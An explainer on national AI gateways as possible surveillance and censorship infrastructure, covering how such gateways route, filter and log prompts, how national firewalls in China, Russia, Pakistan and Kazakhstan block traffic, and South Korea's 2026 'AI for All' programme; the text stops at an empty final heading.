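# National AI gateways as potential surveillance and censorship infrastructure

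## What a national AI gateway is and why governments want one

A national AI gateway is a service, run or controlled by a state, that relays questions and answers between a country's citizens and AI models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. Its operator may be a ministry or a company under contract. Because all the traffic passes through the operator's machines, the operator can read it, block or alter parts of it, and keep a record. A government can use the same software to give its whole population good AI at public expense and to see what people ask.

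The term "national AI gateway" has no settled meaning. Software companies use "AI gateway" for any program that connects users to several models, with no state involved. On the US Department of Commerce's page *The National AI Center*, "national gateway" means an office in San Francisco that helps American AI companies export. Related terms are also used loosely. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) sorts "public AI" into four approaches, from outsourced provision to public options. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) complain that "AI sovereignty" covers everything from national language models to rules on where companies may store data. Nobody has yet shown that any country passes all its citizens' AI use through a single inspecting gateway. So far there are scattered parts: state chatbots, gateways for civil servants, licensing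 rules and internet firewalls.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether she and others in her building may lawfully withhold their rent together. She signs in to the gateway, perhaps with the account she uses for her taxes. The operator now knows who is asking and when, and can refuse her access, cap her use or offer her fewer models than her neighbour gets.

The gateway then selects a model, or uses the one she chose, and sends her question to the provider, the company or institute that runs the model. It does this under its own account, so the provider doesn't need to learn her name. The operator sees which model she wanted and can send the question to a different one, such as a cheaper model, one on domestic servers, or one whose answers on housing law the ministry prefers.

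Before the question (the "prompt") leaves the gateway, a filter may examine it, using a rule or a trained classifier to pass, block, change or flag the text. The filter can do this because the encryption on her connection ends at the gateway. Her device has a secure connection to the operator, and the operator opens a second one to the provider, so in between the operator has her words in plain text. The operator can also add to them. A hidden instruction telling the model to avoid rent strikes would censor the topic without blocking anything.

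AI providers already run filters of this kind. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when its classifiers block a request to its Fable 5 model, it sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifiers also block some harmless requests by design. Notifying the user is Anthropic's policy, and a gateway could switch models without doing so.

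The provider's model then writes the answer. This is the only step the gateway operator does not run, unless it also hosts the model, but the operator has already shaped the input. The provider also sees the question and may keep it. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get around its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

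The gateway can check the answer as it checked the prompt. The operator can then withhold, cut or reword the answer before it reaches the tenant, who has no other copy to compare it with.

After she closes the window, the gateway keeps a log and a preference store. The log records prompts, answers, times and account details. Operators can set how much it records, and some keep the full text while others keep only the time and length. The preference store holds information about a user's tastes, values and circumstances, which the gateway uses to adapt later answers. After this exchange it might hold "rents her home, in dispute with landlord, likes short answers". The operator can read that line without opening any conversations, and can edit it to change the answers to her later questions.

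### Gateways that already run

An operator can switch most of these functions on or off separately, and organisations already buy or build them. *amazee.ai launches private AI gateway for sensitive data* (Salivio, 2026) describes a commercial product that puts GPT, Claude, Gemini and Kimi behind one interface, keeps requests within a chosen region and retains nothing by default. The French state develops an open-source gateway, which the French Government's *Welcome to OpenGateLLM* describes as ready for production. State civil servants can request access to the government's Albert API, according to the API's documentation.

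*Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) gives the fullest account of such a system in daily use, reporting on a six-month pilot with 300 users at Fontys ICT, a Dutch university of applied sciences. Before the pilot, students who could pay for premium chatbots were outpacing those on free versions, and teachers could not tell which tools students had used for the work they were marking. SURF, the Dutch research network, had also warned about how Microsoft's Copilot, the only product the university had licensed, handled data.

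In the pilot, users signed in with their university accounts and used a chat interface similar to ChatGPT's. The gateway sent most questions to servers in Sweden, Germany and France. Some models ran only in the United States, and users could access the newer Claude models among them only after stating a purpose, acknowledging the privacy risk and getting approval. The team gave each person approved for direct programming access a $10 budget and capped spending on the chat service at $500 a month, a limit it never reached. The gateway recorded who used which model and at what cost, but not the content of the conversations. Huijts and Suilen report no privacy incidents.

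This example reflects well on gateways, but two of its details would be concerning in a national one. First, Huijts and Suilen report that "even technically savvy users cannot bypass the restriction" on access, yet a handful of engineers decided which models to offer, without documented criteria or a chain of approval. Huijts and Suilen recognize this problem and want a formal "AI Officer" with authority over such choices. Second, the log recorded no content because the product they picked worked that way, and the architecture didn't require it.

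A Fontys student who disliked this arrangement could use ChatGPT at home. Citizens have that choice only while the state allows access to other AI services. The university could withdraw a student's account, but a government can also prosecute users and link their logins to the tax, health and police records it already holds. People also tell a general chatbot about their debts, symptoms and opinions of the government, which reveal more about their lives than coursework prompts do. If the university abuses its logs, a regulator and courts outside it can step in. A state operator answers to institutions of the same state, and the protection they provide varies greatly between countries.

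### Three forms

Much therefore depends on whether citizens can go round the gateway, and on this point the arrangements that people call gateways differ.

When a state offers access to AI as an optional public service, people can use it or ignore it. America.gov, which the US government opened in September 2026 with Google as technology partner, is optional, though it does not give access to general models. It uses more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about federal services, and is due to handle forms and renewals from 2027 (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). The operator of an optional service learns only what people choose to share with it, and those with reason to fear the state can avoid using it.

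Under a licensed list, the state decides which AI services may operate and shuts out the rest. Requests can go straight to the licensed company without passing through a government system. The company filters and logs the traffic, and the state exercises control through the licence, which sets what the company must refuse, how long it must keep records, and when it must hand them over. China, where public chatbots need official registration, works largely this way, and ChatGPT does not operate there, as the London policy institute Chatham House notes. Strictly speaking, such a list is a gateway only where the state can reach the traffic through the licensed companies.

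Compulsory interception sends all traffic to AI models through a state inspection point, whether or not users signed up. It requires a national firewall that can recognise and block traffic to outside AI services. Even then, it misses open-weight models that people download and run on their own machines. A compulsory gateway could use the same software as an optional one; the main difference is that the state blocks the alternatives.

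### The case for a gateway

The arguments for a "national AI gateway" come from institutions that run gateways and from states pursuing "sovereign AI", meaning domestic control over the models, computers and data a country relies on. Governments seldom argue for a national gateway by name.

Governments want gateways in large part because foreign companies control so much data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel US-headquartered companies to hand over data, even data stored abroad, and Chatham House finds that concern about the law is growing even among US allies. China's rules on state access to data cause similar worry. A gateway can withhold a citizen's name from the provider and send sensitive questions to models on domestic machines. It helps much less when the model runs abroad, because the provider still receives the text, where people mention their employers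 and symptoms. Local servers don't remove the risk if a foreign company owns them. Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues read that promise as an implicit admission that the companies' "sovereign" clouds remain within American reach.

A gateway would also let a state enforce its own law without waiting for each foreign provider to comply. As Huijts and Suilen put it, a gateway "turns compliance into configuration". But the same filter is equally effective at enforcing good and bad laws. Chatham House notes that non-democracies also want AI that fits their values, because they worry about what foreign models might say and how that could affect the regime's stability. It warns that states can use sovereign AI for repression.

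Supporters claim that a national gateway would check for dangerous misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, across every model behind it, including models whose developers do little checking. The gain is small for leading commercial models, which already have filters. It should be largest for open-weight models with weak safeguards, but a determined attacker can run those at home and avoid the gateway.

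Equal access is the strongest of these arguments and the one that least requires inspecting users' conversations. Fontys wanted every student to have good models regardless of income. It achieved this with logins, budgets and routing, without logging conversations, and a state could do the same.

A gateway also lets its operator switch suppliers. Fontys added a new Claude model the day after its release and moved a slow DeepSeek model to a different host through changes at the gateway. A government buying on behalf of millions can use the ability to switch as bargaining power. But whoever controls the gateway decides when to switch, as happened with USAi, a platform where US federal staff can use several companies' models under one agreement. An official at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, told FedScoop that the agency would act as a "curator of sorts". In February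 2026 GSA removed Anthropic from the platform on President Trump's order. The company and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether Anthropic could forbid the use of its tools for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Four weeks later a federal court paused the president's directive, and GSA put Anthropic back. The removal affected officials and contractors at work, whereas a similar order applied to a national gateway would have taken the tool from the public.

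### The June 2026 suspension

The risk of depending on foreign AI suppliers became more concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US government used export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models could also do what the report described. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

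European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about depending on foreign AI. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity in the same article and said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical. The EU relies on outside countries for more than 80% of its technology, and the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

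The people Nolan quotes wanted European models, more data centres, or computing power pooled with countries such as Canada and Singapore. None of them asked for a gateway. The Decoder reported that European researchers were split between heavy joint investment and securing access through contracts and trade policy.

Still, a gateway would have helped that weekend. Anthropic's other models stayed up, and an operator could have moved its users to one of them, or to a competitor's, without anyone opening a new account. But at the frontier, the alternatives are mostly other American companies under the same government. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends portable workloads, with open-weight models as a fallback, but acknowledges that these measures would not close the gap in computing power. Its example is Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, which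 plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors and so remains exposed to American rules on chips. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue more generally that keeping data at home does not end a country's reliance on foreign models and cloud services. A gateway may even add a weakness, since it would put much of a country's AI use behind a single customer account that a foreign government could target.

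The order also gave providers a reason to identify their users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for establishing users' nationality. A national gateway with a state login could do this for a whole population. A future order might then exempt citizens of friendly countries, provided that none of them uses the model anonymously.

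## How national internet firewalls inspect and block traffic

Several states already own the equipment that a compulsory AI gateway would need to block access to other AI services. A national firewall is a set of devices inside a country's networks that monitor traffic and block some of it on the government's behalf. Most rely on deep packet inspection. Networks carry data in small units called packets, and an ordinary router reads only the address on each packet to forward it. A deep packet inspection device also examines the contents and can block, slow or record traffic based on what it finds.

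### One visit to a blocked site

When someone in Shanghai tries to open ChatGPT in a web browser without a tool for getting round the firewall, the browser first asks a directory server, part of the Domain Name System (DNS), for the site's numerical address. These lookups have traditionally been unencrypted, so the firewall can read the site's name. If the name is on its blocklist, the firewall sends back a false address. Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021) explain in *How Great is the Great Firewall?* that the firewall works alongside the traffic and can't delete the true answer. But it usually sits closer to the user than the directory server does, so the false address arrives first and the browser accepts it.

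The user sees only a page that won't load, unless the country redirects the browser to a notice about the block, as Qatar and Thailand do. Without a notice, people may well blame the site or their own connection. China's forged DNS answers contain addresses that belong to unrelated companies such as Facebook and Dropbox. In Turkmenistan the forged answer is 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, according to *Measuring and Evading Turkmenistan's Internet Censorship* (2023).

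If the lookup succeeds, the browser contacts the address it received. The firewall can see the addresses at both ends of the connection and can block all traffic to either one. Doing so can also cut off unrelated sites, because a hosting company may serve many sites from a single address.

Next the browser asks for an encrypted (https) connection. Its opening message usually includes the site's name unencrypted, because a server that hosts many sites has to know which one the visitor wants before encryption can start. China's firewall reads that name too. When it finds a forbidden one, it sends both computers forged packets that make them close the connection (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024, *GFWeb*). It also interferes with further attempts to connect between the same two computers. Earlier studies had measured this interference at 90 seconds, but *GFWeb* found that it lasted up to 350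 seconds for some sites.

When a connection is encrypted, the firewall can still tell which site a person is using, when, and how much data passes, but it can't read the pages or the questions someone types into a chatbot. On older, unencrypted connections, it can read everything and block a single page because of a keyword. With an encrypted service, it has to block the whole site or allow all of it, so it can't stop ChatGPT from discussing one banned topic while letting through questions about chemistry homework.

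A censor can also slow a site down. This requires a device directly in the path of the traffic that discards packets above a set rate. Users have trouble recognising this as censorship because ordinary congestion looks much the same.

### China's Great Firewall

China's filtering system dates from the late 1990s. Its centrally managed devices sit in the networks at the country's borders. The government publishes no list of what it blocks, but researchers can reconstruct one because the firewall reacts to forbidden domain names in traffic from either direction. The 2021 team sent name lookups from the United States to two of its own machines in China that could not answer them, so any answer that came back came from the firewall.

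Between April and December 2020 the team tested 534 million domains (site names) this way and found 311,000 that the firewall blocked. About 41,000 of these, or 13%, appeared to be blocked by mistake because of loose text matching. For example, the firewall blocked any name that ended in "torproject.org", the address of an anonymity tool, which included mentorproject.org. The rules for three short names, 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com, blocked some 15,000 unrelated sites. Only 1.3% of the names that triggered blocking were among the 100,000 most popular sites, which probably helps explain why so many errors went uncorrected, since few people would notice that a little-known site was missing.

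The mistakes also spread abroad. Hoang and colleagues found false records for 77,000 censored domains in popular public directory servers that people outside China use, including Google's and Cloudflare's.

The *GFWeb* study, by an overlapping team, tested the filters that act after the lookup from February 2022 to September 2023. Out of about a billion names, it found 943,000 registered domains blocked on unencrypted connections and 55,000 on encrypted ones. These totals can't be compared with the 2021 figure to measure growth, because they count a different unit and test different filters. After the 2021 paper published the rules that caused the most over-blocking, nine of the ten worst were fixed by adding a dot at the start of each. A few overly broad rules remained.

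The same study found that the firewall began blocking AI sites around April 2023, when China's internet regulator released draft rules for generative AI. The blocked domains included chat.openai.com, huggingface.co and many with "GPT" in their names. Hoang and colleagues interpret this partly as protectionism, since many domestic AI services reached the market soon afterwards. Hugging Face is the main site from which developers download open-weight models, so blocking it makes those models harder to get. Once a model is running on someone's laptop, a firewall can't inspect its use.

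*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) describes a separate test that queried about 125,000 DNS servers in China for 61 AI-related domains. China apparently blocked 14 of the domains, and 97% of the answers for ChatGPT were false. None of the 61 was blocked in Hong Kong or Macao. The blocking therefore follows the mainland's network border more closely than the national border.

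In August 2023, people in Henan, China's third most populous province, began to complain that they couldn't open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu, Zohaib and colleagues (2025), in *A Wall Behind A Wall*, rented servers in seven Chinese cities and found that Henan had its own firewall in addition to the national one. It inspected traffic leaving the province, even when the destination was elsewhere in China. They found only the national firewall in the other six cities. Researchers had long thought of Chinese filtering as a single system with a single policy.

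Henan's firewall was technically cruder than the national system and much more aggressive. Between November 2023 and March 2025, with a gap of several months in the measurements, it blocked 4.2 million domains at one time or another, more than five times as many as the national firewall. Much of the difference came from blanket rules, such as one that blocked every address ending in ".com.au", the usual ending for Australian businesses. In a test of 10,000 popular sites, however, the national firewall blocked more, about 479 compared with about 122 for Henan's.

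Wu and colleagues also found that measuring from outside China, as much of the earlier counting did, gives totals that are too low. The national firewall blocked 68 of the 10,000 sites, including google.com and nyt.com, only when the request came from inside China. Henan's firewall ignored all incoming traffic, so researchers without a server in Henan would have missed it entirely.

### Russia: from a list to a box

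Russia began with a registry of banned sites, created under a 2012 law that its sponsors presented as a way to protect children. The communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept the registry, and every internet provider had to block the sites on it but could choose its own method. Russia has thousands of private providers, so the results were uneven. Some bought commercial filtering equipment, while others used free software or wrote their own.

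Russia then restricted ways to bypass its registry of blocked sites. From November 2017 it required virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, to block the listed sites for their Russian users or be blocked themselves. In 2018 it barred providers from mentioning ways to bypass a block in the notice shown to users, according to Meduza's *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026). That year the authorities also tried to block the messaging app Telegram, but failed and caused widespread outages on other sites.

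The failure led to the "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019. It requires providers to install state-supplied inspection devices, known by the Russian initials TSPU, in their networks. The devices cost providers nothing, and Roskomnadzor controls them centrally, so it no longer has to rely on thousands of companies to act on a list it sends them.

The first known use was against Twitter. On 10 March 2021 Roskomnadzor announced that it was slowing the site on all mobile services and half of landline services because Twitter had not removed content that Russia considered unlawful. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021), in *Throttling Twitter*, began measuring the slowdown within hours through connections inside the country. To find what triggered it, they recorded an ordinary visit to Twitter and replayed the traffic to their own server, changing parts of it each time. A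 Twitter domain name in the opening message of an encrypted connection was enough. The devices then discarded packets above a rate of 130 to 150 kilobits per second, which makes pictures load slowly and video unusable. The behaviour was almost identical across providers, which suggested central control.

On its first day, the rule affected far more than Twitter. The Record's *Academics* (2021) reported that the network analyst Doug Madory noticed Russia seemed to be restricting every domain containing "t.co", the address of Twitter's link shortener, including microsoft.com and reddit.com. China's rule against torproject.org had the same flaw. The websites of the Kremlin and Roskomnadzor also failed that day, according to Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021). Officials blamed a fault at the state-owned provider Rostelekom, and nobody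 has shown that the Twitter rule was responsible. When the researchers tested the 100,000 most popular sites, only t.co and twitter.com were slow, so the regulator had presumably narrowed the rule by then.

Under this pressure, Twitter removed 91% of the content on Russia's list, without Russia having to ban the site. On 17 May Roskomnadzor lifted the slowdown on landlines but kept it on mobile connections. A government could use the same method to steer people towards its own AI service, by slowing foreign chatbots so much that most users give up on them.

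A year later the devices were widespread. For *TSPU*, Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022) probed about four million connected machines in Russia and found more than a million behind at least one device. About 70% of those machines were within two network steps of the device, whereas China's filters sit at the border. The team's three home connections in Russia were heavily censored, but its rented servers in data centres were hardly censored at all. The devices also blocked addresses that weren't in the official registry, so after 2019 the registry was no longer a complete public record of what the state blocked.

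After Russia invaded Ukraine, the state used the system extensively. Russian providers slowed Twitter from 26 February 2022 and had blocked it by 4 March, when they also began blocking Facebook, according to *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022) by OONI, a project that measures censorship with the help of volunteers. Within days, they blocked the BBC, Deutsche Welle and the exiled Russian outlet Meduza.

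dekoder's *Whitelist (Internetzensur)* (2026) reports that since about 2024 Russia has been moving from blocking sites it dislikes towards permitting only those it has approved. In August 2026 the digital ministry told hosting companies to move approved sites into separate address ranges, a scheme that the security service, the FSB, had already endorsed, according to The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) ("Internet operators told to create a separate network for Russians out of 'white list' sites"). An approved list would suit a national AI gateway because it blocks new foreign chatbots by default, whereas a state with a blocklist has to find and ban each one.

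Russia's internet restrictions have caused serious damage. In March 2026 the authorities shut down mobile internet across much of Moscow for nearly three weeks, which disrupted shops and the metro. In the spring they blocked Telegram, and an attempt to block VPN traffic broke banking apps and state services. Global Voices' *AI warfare triggers Putin, as Kremlin moves to dismantle the last pieces* (2026) reports that half of the country's internet services stopped working. The software executive Nataliya Kasperskaya gave a similar estimate in a post that she later deleted and apologised for, so the figure is best treated as an impression.

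Russia's blocking of messaging apps has also been incomplete. Telegram's owner, Pavel Durov, who benefits from reporting a high number, said that nearly 65 million people in Russia still used the app every day after the block. In October, WhatsApp's Russian audience on Android phones grew for the first time since Russia began blocking the app, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026), which cites the analytics firm Digital Budget.

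The Russian government has responded by budgeting a record 60 billion rubles for traffic filtering over the next three years. In late October the digital ministry was considering a plan to pass all foreign traffic through the TSPU devices and cap how much of it each person may use, but said it was too early to tell which measures would reach the final bill. Such a cap would affect even people who have never used a VPN, because Russian sites often load fonts, images or video from abroad, according to Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs*.

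Two other Russian measures go beyond inspecting traffic in transit. Russian platforms such as the search engine Yandex and the social network VK must now refuse users who connect through a VPN, check users' devices for signs of one, and pass the findings to the authorities, according to Global Voices. *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* (Eckel) describes a proposal for a government-run VPN that has reportedly left the industry unimpressed. Both measures would place the state at one end of the connection instead of at a point along it. Russia may also block foreign AI services in 2027, according to Global Voices.

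### Firewalls for export

China took decades to build its firewall, and Russia built a national system in under three years. Governments can now buy such a system instead of building one. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, builds censorship systems for China and for foreign governments. In September 2025, a leak exposed 572 gibibytes of internal documents, source code and software from Geedge and a related research laboratory called MESA. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* notes that many of the laboratory's staff and students also appear as contributors in the company's code records.

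The trade site Daily Security Review reports that the client governments named in the files are Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. The research group InterSecLab found that Frontiir, an internet provider in Myanmar, had installed Geedge hardware in its data centres that could track people online and block websites and VPNs. Frontiir had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain. It denied helping with censorship or surveillance, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025).

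Pakistan is the best documented case, because Amnesty International (2025) had already spent months investigating its surveillance when the files became available. Its new firewall, the second version of its Web Monitoring System, uses Geedge technology. The equipment sits where international cables come ashore or connect to the national network, according to slides on the investigation shown at the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. This is closer to China's arrangement than to Russia's. Pakistan was blocking more than 650,000 websites, according to The Express Tribune's *Amnesty calls out Pakistan for mass telecom surveillance* (2025). The same article reports that the state can also spy on four million phones, through a separate phone-tapping system.

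Companies outside China also supply censorship technology. Amnesty International traced Pakistan's surveillance and censorship technology to companies in Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, China, Canada and the United States. An early version of the Geedge firewall in Pakistan ran on equipment left over from an older system by Sandvine, a company founded in Canada. Geedge also used a licensing product from a subsidiary of Thales, the French defence group, to set time limits on its clients' access to the software. Thales replied that the firewall doesn't need its product to work. Even if that is true, the time limits make a government that buys censorship software abroad dependent on a foreign supplier, which can decline to renew its access.

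Researchers are still analyzing the leaked Geedge Networks files. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib et al., 2026) extracts 6.9 million domains from them, though a domain's presence in the leak doesn't show that anyone blocked it. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker et al., August 2026) is the first published analysis of the source code of a core component of a national firewall. Earlier researchers had inferred how such systems work by sending them traffic and observing the responses.

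### Kazakhstan's certificate

None of these systems can read encrypted traffic, and Kazakhstan tried to remove that obstacle. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, the site proves its identity with a certificate, which the browser accepts only if an authority on its built-in list has vouched for it. In July 2019 Kazakh internet providers told customers to add a state-issued certificate to that list. Adding it let the state's equipment pose as any website to that customer. The equipment could accept the user's connection as if it were Facebook, decrypt and read the traffic, then encrypt it again and pass it on to the real Facebook. Xue and colleagues list the episode among the interception attacks that governments have carried out.

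The Kazakh government called off the trial in early August. Later that month Google, Mozilla and Apple changed their browsers to reject the certificate, even on devices whose owners had installed it. Kazakhstan tried again in December 2020 with a new certificate, which Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft also blocked.

Browser makers could reject Kazakhstan's interception because the state's equipment had to impersonate Facebook or Google, which browsers could detect, and because the companies were outside Kazakhstan's control. A national AI gateway also has two encrypted connections with readable text between them, but it doesn't impersonate another site. Users choose to connect to the gateway, its certificate is genuine, and the encryption protects their questions on the way to the operator, so browser makers have nothing to reject.

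A national AI gateway would restore a state's ability to inspect and selectively block content, which firewalls have been losing because of encryption. Its operator could block one question and allow the next, just as the Great Firewall could block single pages when most of the web was unencrypted. The firewall would only have to block foreign AI services by name, which China's already does.

A gateway would also be harder to study from outside. Researchers could count China's blocked sites because the firewall reacts to anyone's traffic, including traffic from an American university. A gateway with a state login would respond only to account holders, and it could treat each of them differently. To map its rules, researchers would need many real accounts inside the country, and the operator would know who held each one.

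## How states bring citizens' AI use into approved services

A government can see, steer or restrict what its citizens ask AI only if their questions pass through a service it has some power over. Blocking foreign chatbots doesn't force people to use a domestic one. South Korea is trying to attract people with free chatbots. China licenses the services that may operate and blocks many of the others. Russia has written a preference for domestic AI into law, and the United States has launched a chatbot that answers only questions about federal services.

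### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea plans to open three free AI services to all its residents on 15 December 2026. The science ministry calls the programme "AI for all" in English, though the Korean name is closer to "Everyone's AI". The telecoms companies SK Telecom and KT, and Kakao, which owns the country's main messaging app, each lead a consortium that has built one of the services. The companies were completing their final reviews in early December, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

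The ministry opened bidding in July, chose the three operators on 28 August and wanted a beta test in September. The operators began a closed test in October instead, and on 1 December it was still limited to people connected with the services, as 송 (2026) reported in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시* ("Public AI service 'AI for All' launches on the 15th"). Outsiders have therefore had little chance to examine the chatbots before the whole country can use them. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet that the chatbots had reached 90% of the performance of paid foreign services. That figure is hard to check, since a ministry official had said in July that users' impressions mattered more than benchmark scores.

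Each operator must offer a general chatbot, comparable to ChatGPT, and a public-service agent that acts on the user's behalf. The agent is meant to find benefits a person qualifies for, check the conditions and eventually file the application. The basic functions of both must be free and unlimited, though operators may charge for extra features or show advertisements. The ministry wants to turn the service into what Bae calls a "one-agent-for-every-citizen model" from 2027, as Nam (2026) reports in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*. Bae expects the model to be finished at the end of that year.

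The South Korean government presents its AI programme as a matter of equal access. *Everyone's AI*, a critical column published by the American non-profit Democracy at Work, cites a survey behind the programme which found that 59% of the population had used AI, compared with 32% of older, low-income and other "digitally vulnerable" residents. The programme is also industrial policy, because most Koreans who use chatbots use foreign ones, and a guaranteed domestic audience would help Korean model developers compete.

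The rules on models serve that industrial aim. At least 50% of a service's AI use must run on Korean models that meet the ministry's standard for independent development, which includes training a model from scratch. At least 30% must run on Korean models from companies other than the operator. Operators may use foreign models only for work that Korean ones do badly, such as very hard reasoning or handling images and sound. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* and Democracy at Work both add the two quotas together, which would make the services at least 80% Korean. The ministry's explanation points to a lower floor. An official said that a company without its own model could meet both quotas by using other firms' Korean models for half the work, as 안 (2026) reports in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* ("'AI for All' for the whole population: beta in September, service in December").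 If the quotas overlap this way, other models could in principle do up to half the work, within the limits on foreign ones. The ministry was considering measuring the shares by output tokens, the word fragments that a model generates.

The government is supplying up to 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors this year. Its July plan for three winners gave 256 to the highest-ranked bidder and 128 to each of the others, subject to adjustment. Nam estimated that 256 processors could serve about 18.4 million people a day. One B200 running a medium-sized model generates about 10,000 tokens a second, and Nam assumed that each user asks four questions a day and receives 500-token answers, with peak demand at six times the daily average. By the same arithmetic, all 512 could serve about 37 million people, more than the 23 million Koreans who use generative AI by the government's estimate but fewer than the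 51 million residents to whom it has promised unlimited use.

The estimate is optimistic because it assumes a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). SK Telecom's A.X K1 has about 500 billion, so each processor would serve far fewer people. Agents also use more computing power than chatbots. Operators that run short would have to send more questions to smaller models or ration the service, regardless of what the rules guarantee.

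### What the state controls in the Korean services

These services closely resemble the gateway described earlier, as KT's design shows. Users will sign in with an account at Daum, a web portal whose operator belongs to the consortium. KT's platform then picks a model to suit the question. Solar Pro 4, made by the Korean company Upstage, handles complex documents and reasoning, while the cheaper Solar Mini 4 identifies what users want when they ask simpler questions. The platform uses the same connection format as OpenAI's, so KT can easily add or replace models, according to 안 (2026), in *여행 검색하면 숙소 예약부터 일정 알림까지* ("From booking rooms to calendar alerts when you search for a trip").

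At first, KT's service will explain how to complete application forms but won't enter people's personal details for them, which the company attributes to the risk of leaks and mistaken bookings. In the first half of 2027, KT plans to let people use one login for the AI and its partners' shopping, property, education and payment card services. People will also be able to use the AI within the partners' sites. A single account could then connect someone's questions about a job loss with their search for cheaper flats.

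SK Telecom plans to offer its assistant by phone call, text message and app. It also wants to connect the assistant to Government24, the state's online services portal, to help people obtain official certificates. Kakao will put its assistant in KakaoTalk, the messaging app that 97% of Korean internet users rely on, according to Democracy at Work.

In all three services, a private company runs the account system, the model selection and the log. The state chooses the companies and sets the quotas that constrain model selection. It also supplies processors, plans to pay nationwide operating costs from 2027, and decides which government systems the agents can access. This gives the state strong influence over the companies, because an operator that loses its contract loses its subsidy. The ministry official quoted in July suggested replacing operators with very few users after an annual review.

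"AI for All" is a national AI gateway in a loose sense, since companies operate it under contract to the state. They can technically read what passes through it, but nobody has shown that the government can. Democracy at Work wrongly calls the service "government-operated", which makes its warnings sound more settled than they are. The official said that the companies store, manage and are responsible for user data, and that the government will closely watch how the companies use it. He did not say what this would involve. Access to a company's records could reveal a great deal about individual users, while its audit reports would reveal little.

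In mid-November there was also no common standard for which public data and administrative systems private companies' agents could use. 이 (2026) reports in *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시* ("Free 'AI for All' for the whole nation launches next month") that public agencies were unwilling to give the companies blanket access. Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the privacy regulator, argued in September that one-time consent is not enough for AI agents, and that organisations should have to show continuously that an agent is using its powers properly. The government planned to decide these matters in the few weeks between the beta test and the launch.

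### Whether Koreans can leave

The Korean services are optional. People can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and "AI for All" does not inspect what they do there. Those who use the Korean services can choose among three operators, so a single company's filtering or logging does not apply to everyone. South Korea did suspend downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025 over its data collection, but that was a privacy measure against one company. The state has not used its power over app stores to promote its own service.

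People will feel pressure to use the service because of what it offers. 이 reports that 38.6% of 1,000 adults aged 20 to 59 surveyed in November wanted help with finding and applying for government support. If agents connected to government systems become the easiest way to claim a benefit, people who depend on benefits will lose more by staying away than people who don't. Many of them belong to the groups with the least experience of AI, who are also the least likely to know which settings to change or which questions to avoid asking.

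At the 1 December cabinet meeting, President Lee Jae Myung proposed a further inducement, a "data dividend" that would grow with a person's use of the service. He reasoned that people's use makes it smarter. Bae spoke of designing the programme so that citizens produce data and economic value as well as consume answers. The dividend, which is only an idea so far, would pay people to share more with a service they could otherwise use sparingly, and the money would matter most to the poorest people.

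Operators have a financial reason to want users' data. Democracy at Work reports that, under the bidding notice, state support ends on 31 December 2030. Operators must develop their own income by then, and the notice lists users' prompts as an asset for doing so. The ministry official said that companies could use personal data with consent, or use conversations to improve the service after removing or disguising personal details. The Dutch university pilot shows that a gateway can work without recording conversations, but the Korean programme's financing gives operators an incentive to record them.

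### Logs, police access and users' records in Korea

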